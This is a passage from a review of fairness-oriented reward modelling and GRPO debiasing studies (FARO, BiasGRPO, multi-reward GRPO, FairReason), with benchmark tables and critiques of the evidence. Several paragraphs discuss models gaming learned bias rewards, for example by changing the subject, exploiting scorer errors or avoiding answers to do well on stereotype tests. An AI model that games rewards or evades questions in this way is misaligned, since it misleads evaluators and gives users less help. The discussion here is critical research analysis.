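| Counterfactual gap | .062 ± .021 | .063 ± .027 | .047 ± .021 | .067 ± .026 | .042 ± .008 |

Each version of FARO had the smallest gap on the measure it constrained. The demographic parity gap fell by .030, from .037 to .007, which is slightly more than the baseline's spread of .026. For equalized odds, the baseline's spread is larger than its average gap, so the improvement could be noise. The differences in accuracy are smaller than the spreads, so there is no sign that FARO lowered accuracy and no good evidence that it raised it.

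For language models, Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. The answer choices for each question are two people and "unknown". In *disambiguated* questions the text gives the answer, while in *ambiguous* ones it doesn't, so "unknown" is always correct. A bias score measures how far the answers lean towards stereotypes, and zero means no lean. The table gives this score for ambiguous questions.

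| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

The bias score fell in all nine cases. Accuracy on disambiguated questions changed by between −1.9 and +1.0 points. For Gemma with demographic parity, the share of "unknown" answers to ambiguous questions stayed about the same (63.9% before and 63.2% after), so more frequent refusals to choose can't explain the lower bias score. Instead, the remaining wrong answers were more evenly divided between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped ones.

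It is less clear that the constraints caused the improvement. The original scores come from language models answering the questions, whereas the FARO scores come from reward models picking the option with the highest reward. The table has no reward model trained on PRISM without the constraints, which would separate their effect from that of the training. PRISM and BBQ also concern different people. The constraints equalize how well the reward model agrees with groups of users, while BBQ measures stereotypes about the people in the questions.

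In another test, a reward model chose the best of ten responses to prompts from HolisticBias, which mention many kinds of identity, and a separate classifier measured toxicity. With the equalized odds constraint, the chosen responses from Gemma were on average 0.193 times as toxic as its ordinary responses. The ratio was 0.925 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.911 for Qwen. For Gemma and Phi, this constraint reduced toxicity the most, although it had the smallest effect on BBQ bias.

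The paper does not describe any reinforcement-learning run with a FARO reward. It outlines how to add the same penalty to the DPO and GRPO losses, but reports no results for either. It is therefore still an open question whether the reward's fairness transfers to a trained policy.

### BiasGRPO

Some methods score each response for bias instead of comparing groups. They train the policy with ordinary GRPO, so no group's prompts get extra weight. For *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) built such a scorer from 2,930 sentences from three bias tests, one of them BBQ. They arranged the sentences in sets of four, and three commercial language models took turns picking the most and least biased sentence in each set. A statistical model turned these choices into scores from 0 (very biased) to 1 (unbiased). They then trained a small language model, with about 100 million parameters, to predict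 the scores.

The scorer is only a rough measure of bias. On 1,000 texts, its scores had a rank correlation of .47 with an independent measure of attacks on identity, compared with .38 for the next-best scorer. Some of the training scores seem to reflect unpleasantness as much as prejudice. For instance, "The parking attendant is an inattentive parent" has a score of .61.

A graded score lets GRPO learn from a prompt even when all the responses are biased, because the least biased one still gets a positive advantage. With right-or-wrong rewards, those responses would all get the same reward, and therefore zero advantage. But dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small errors in the scores. Four responses with scores of .80, .80, .82 and .82 get advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0, 0, 1 and 1.

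Reddy and colleagues trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with no earlier training on human preferences, on about 21,000 prompts with four rollouts each. They compared GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and the IPO variant of DPO. BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts measure the toxicity of text, and TruthfulQA tests knowledge of common misconceptions.

| Test | Original Phi-2 | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
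|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD, toxicity | .0293 | .0222 | .0268 | .0140 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity | .0282 | .0234 | .0262 | .0198 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions correct | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| TruthfulQA, correct | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |

GRPO was significantly better than the original model and both baselines on all three bias tests, and TruthfulQA showed no loss of knowledge. The toxicity results are the most convincing because they come from a different classifier than the one used for the reward. Another scorer, based on human judgments, also lowered BOLD toxicity, to .0219, though this was a smaller reduction.

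The BBQ result is weaker, because even the GRPO model scored below the 33% expected from choosing at random among three options. With eight rollouts instead of four, its score rose to 37.8%. BBQ also supplied sentences for the reward model, so it isn't a fully independent test. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO again reduced toxicity, but BBQ accuracy fell from 48.7% to 47.2%, the lowest of the four models. They suggest that the training data contained too few questions of this kind. TruthfulQA accuracy was 95.47% for all four versions of Llama, so it provides little information about side effects.

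The number of rollouts made a large difference. With two rollouts, BOLD toxicity was .0243 and BBQ accuracy was 27.8%, hardly better than for the original model. Normalizing two unequal rewards always gives +1 and −1, so a large reduction in bias produces the same training signal as a small one.

In one published example, the GRPO model was given a post claiming that there is a jihadist in the White House and continued with a remark about a friend who had served in the US Army. Reddy and colleagues see this as a successful refusal to engage. But it may be a side effect of the reward, which contained no measure of relevance, so the model could easily earn a high score by changing the subject. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions would not detect such changes of subject.

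### Several rewards at once

Deng and Ji (2025), in *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models*, tried to prevent such shortcuts by also rewarding the quality of the text. Their English-language dataset covered discrimination in China by region, ethnicity and occupation. Language models generated most of its 3,000 to 4,000 prompts and responses, and the researchers labelled each one neutral or discriminatory. A classifier trained on these labels scored every response for fairness by estimating the probability that the response was neutral.

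The rest of the reward was a "form" score that combined relevance to the prompt (30%), suitable length (25%), not copying the prompt (20%), fluency (15%) and lack of repetition (10%). Fairness made up a third of the total reward in the first 30% of training, half in the middle, and about 64% in the last 30%.

This balance still allows shortcuts. In the last part of training, a bland response with a fairness score of 1 and a form score of .5 earns a total reward of .82, while a better-written response with .8 on both earns .80. Early in training, the bland response would have earned .67 and the better-written one .80.

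After training with four rollouts per prompt, Llama 3.1's fairness score rose from .74 to .93. Relevance rose from .81 to .84, and fluency fell from .88 to .87. The study compared the trained model only with the original, so it can't show whether GRPO or the combined reward worked better than a simpler method.

The fairness result is also difficult to interpret because the measure appears to be the same classifier that supplied the reward. If so, an increase shows that the policy learned to score well on the classifier, as it was trained to do. The classifier was 99.7% accurate on validation data, but those data probably resembled its training set, and a policy trained for high scores can produce forms of bias that were not in that set. A separate test or human ratings would be needed to show whether the text became less biased.

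### Bias and reasoning in FairReason

In *FairReason*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided a learned bias score by training on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They trained the text model Qwen3-8B on BBQ, and the vision-language models Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on VLBiasBench, a similar test with images. Fixed rules determined the reward, and each prompt had five rollouts. They compared this reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and with distillation, in which the model learns from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o4-mini.

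With about 3,000 training questions, GRPO gave the best results for all three models. On ambiguous BBQ questions, Qwen3-8B's score rose from .79 to .87. On VLBiasBench, the scores of the two vision-language models rose from .35 and .38 to .54.

The researchers then mixed questions about bias with reasoning problems while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The table shows the GRPO results, with accuracy in per cent for the four mathematics tests. The first three columns of scores are for Qwen3-8B and the last three for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

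| Share of bias questions | BBQ | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | VLBiasBench | Geometry-3K | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | .82 | 71.0 | 43.0 | .78 | 70.0 | 53.2 |
| 5% | .83 | 67.0 | 41.5 | .79 | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| 10% | .84 | 63.0 | 40.0 | .80 | 66.0 | 49.0 |
| 20% | .87 | 61.5 | 38.5 | .82 | 63.5 | 47.0 |
| 40% | .86 | 58.0 | 37.0 | .81 | 60.5 | 45.5 |
| 100% | .88 | 52.0 | 31.0 | .83 | 56.0 | 41.0 |

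(The paper doesn't explain why VLBiasBench scores are so much higher here than in the first experiment.)

Pan and colleagues recommend a mixture with about 20% bias questions, which they report "cuts stereotype scores by 10%" while keeping 88% of reasoning accuracy. The 88% is consistent with the table, where this mixture keeps between 87% and 91% of the accuracy reached without bias questions, depending on the test. The 10% appears to refer to the rise from .79 to .87 on BBQ, where the score measures correct answers. The comparable rise within the table is from .82 to .87, or 6%.

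The 20% mixture gained 5 percentage points on BBQ but lost 9.5 on MATH-500 and 4.5 on AIME. The vision-language model gained 4 on VLBiasBench but lost more than 6 on each mathematics test. A developer who cares mainly about reasoning might not accept this tradeoff. Some of the loss comes from having fewer reasoning problems, but replacing only 5% of them lowered MATH-500 by 4 points. The table doesn't include the spread across runs, so it is unclear how much of that drop is noise. Adding bias questions to the full set of reasoning problems might have hurt reasoning less, but the fixed budget didn't allow it.

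### Fewer stereotypes and equal accuracy

None of these three studies measures whether the policy is equally accurate for different groups. BiasGRPO reports separate results for race, gender and religion, but these are topics of the prompts, not groups of users or patients. A clinical model could stop producing stereotypes and still miss pneumonia more often in patients over 75 than in younger patients. Equal diagnostic accuracy also doesn't show that a model's written answers are free of stereotypes.

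A model can also improve on a stereotype test by avoiding answers. A policy that always chooses "unknown" would get every ambiguous BBQ question right and every disambiguated one wrong. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) found a milder form of this in models instructed to watch for bias. They avoided answering more often, and their accuracy fell on questions whose context gave the answer. The study used instructions, not reinforcement learning, but a reward for unbiased answers could have the same effect. BiasGRPO's evaluation would not detect this effect because it used only the ambiguous questions.

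As with any reward model, the policy may also learn to exploit the mistakes of a learned bias scorer. The same problem arises in image generation. In *HoloFair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with a reward for balanced depictions of gender, age and race, and also examined ways the generator could exploit that reward.

A bias scorer can still be tested on group error rates. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) used a learned fairness score to reweight a language model's sampled answers before combining them into a decision. In a task based on online comments that mention religion, the equalized odds gap was more than 60 percentage points, and using the score reduced it by more than 10 points. Across the tasks, accuracy did not fall. The method doesn't change the policy, so this result doesn't show what would happen if GRPO trained a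 policy to maximize the same score.
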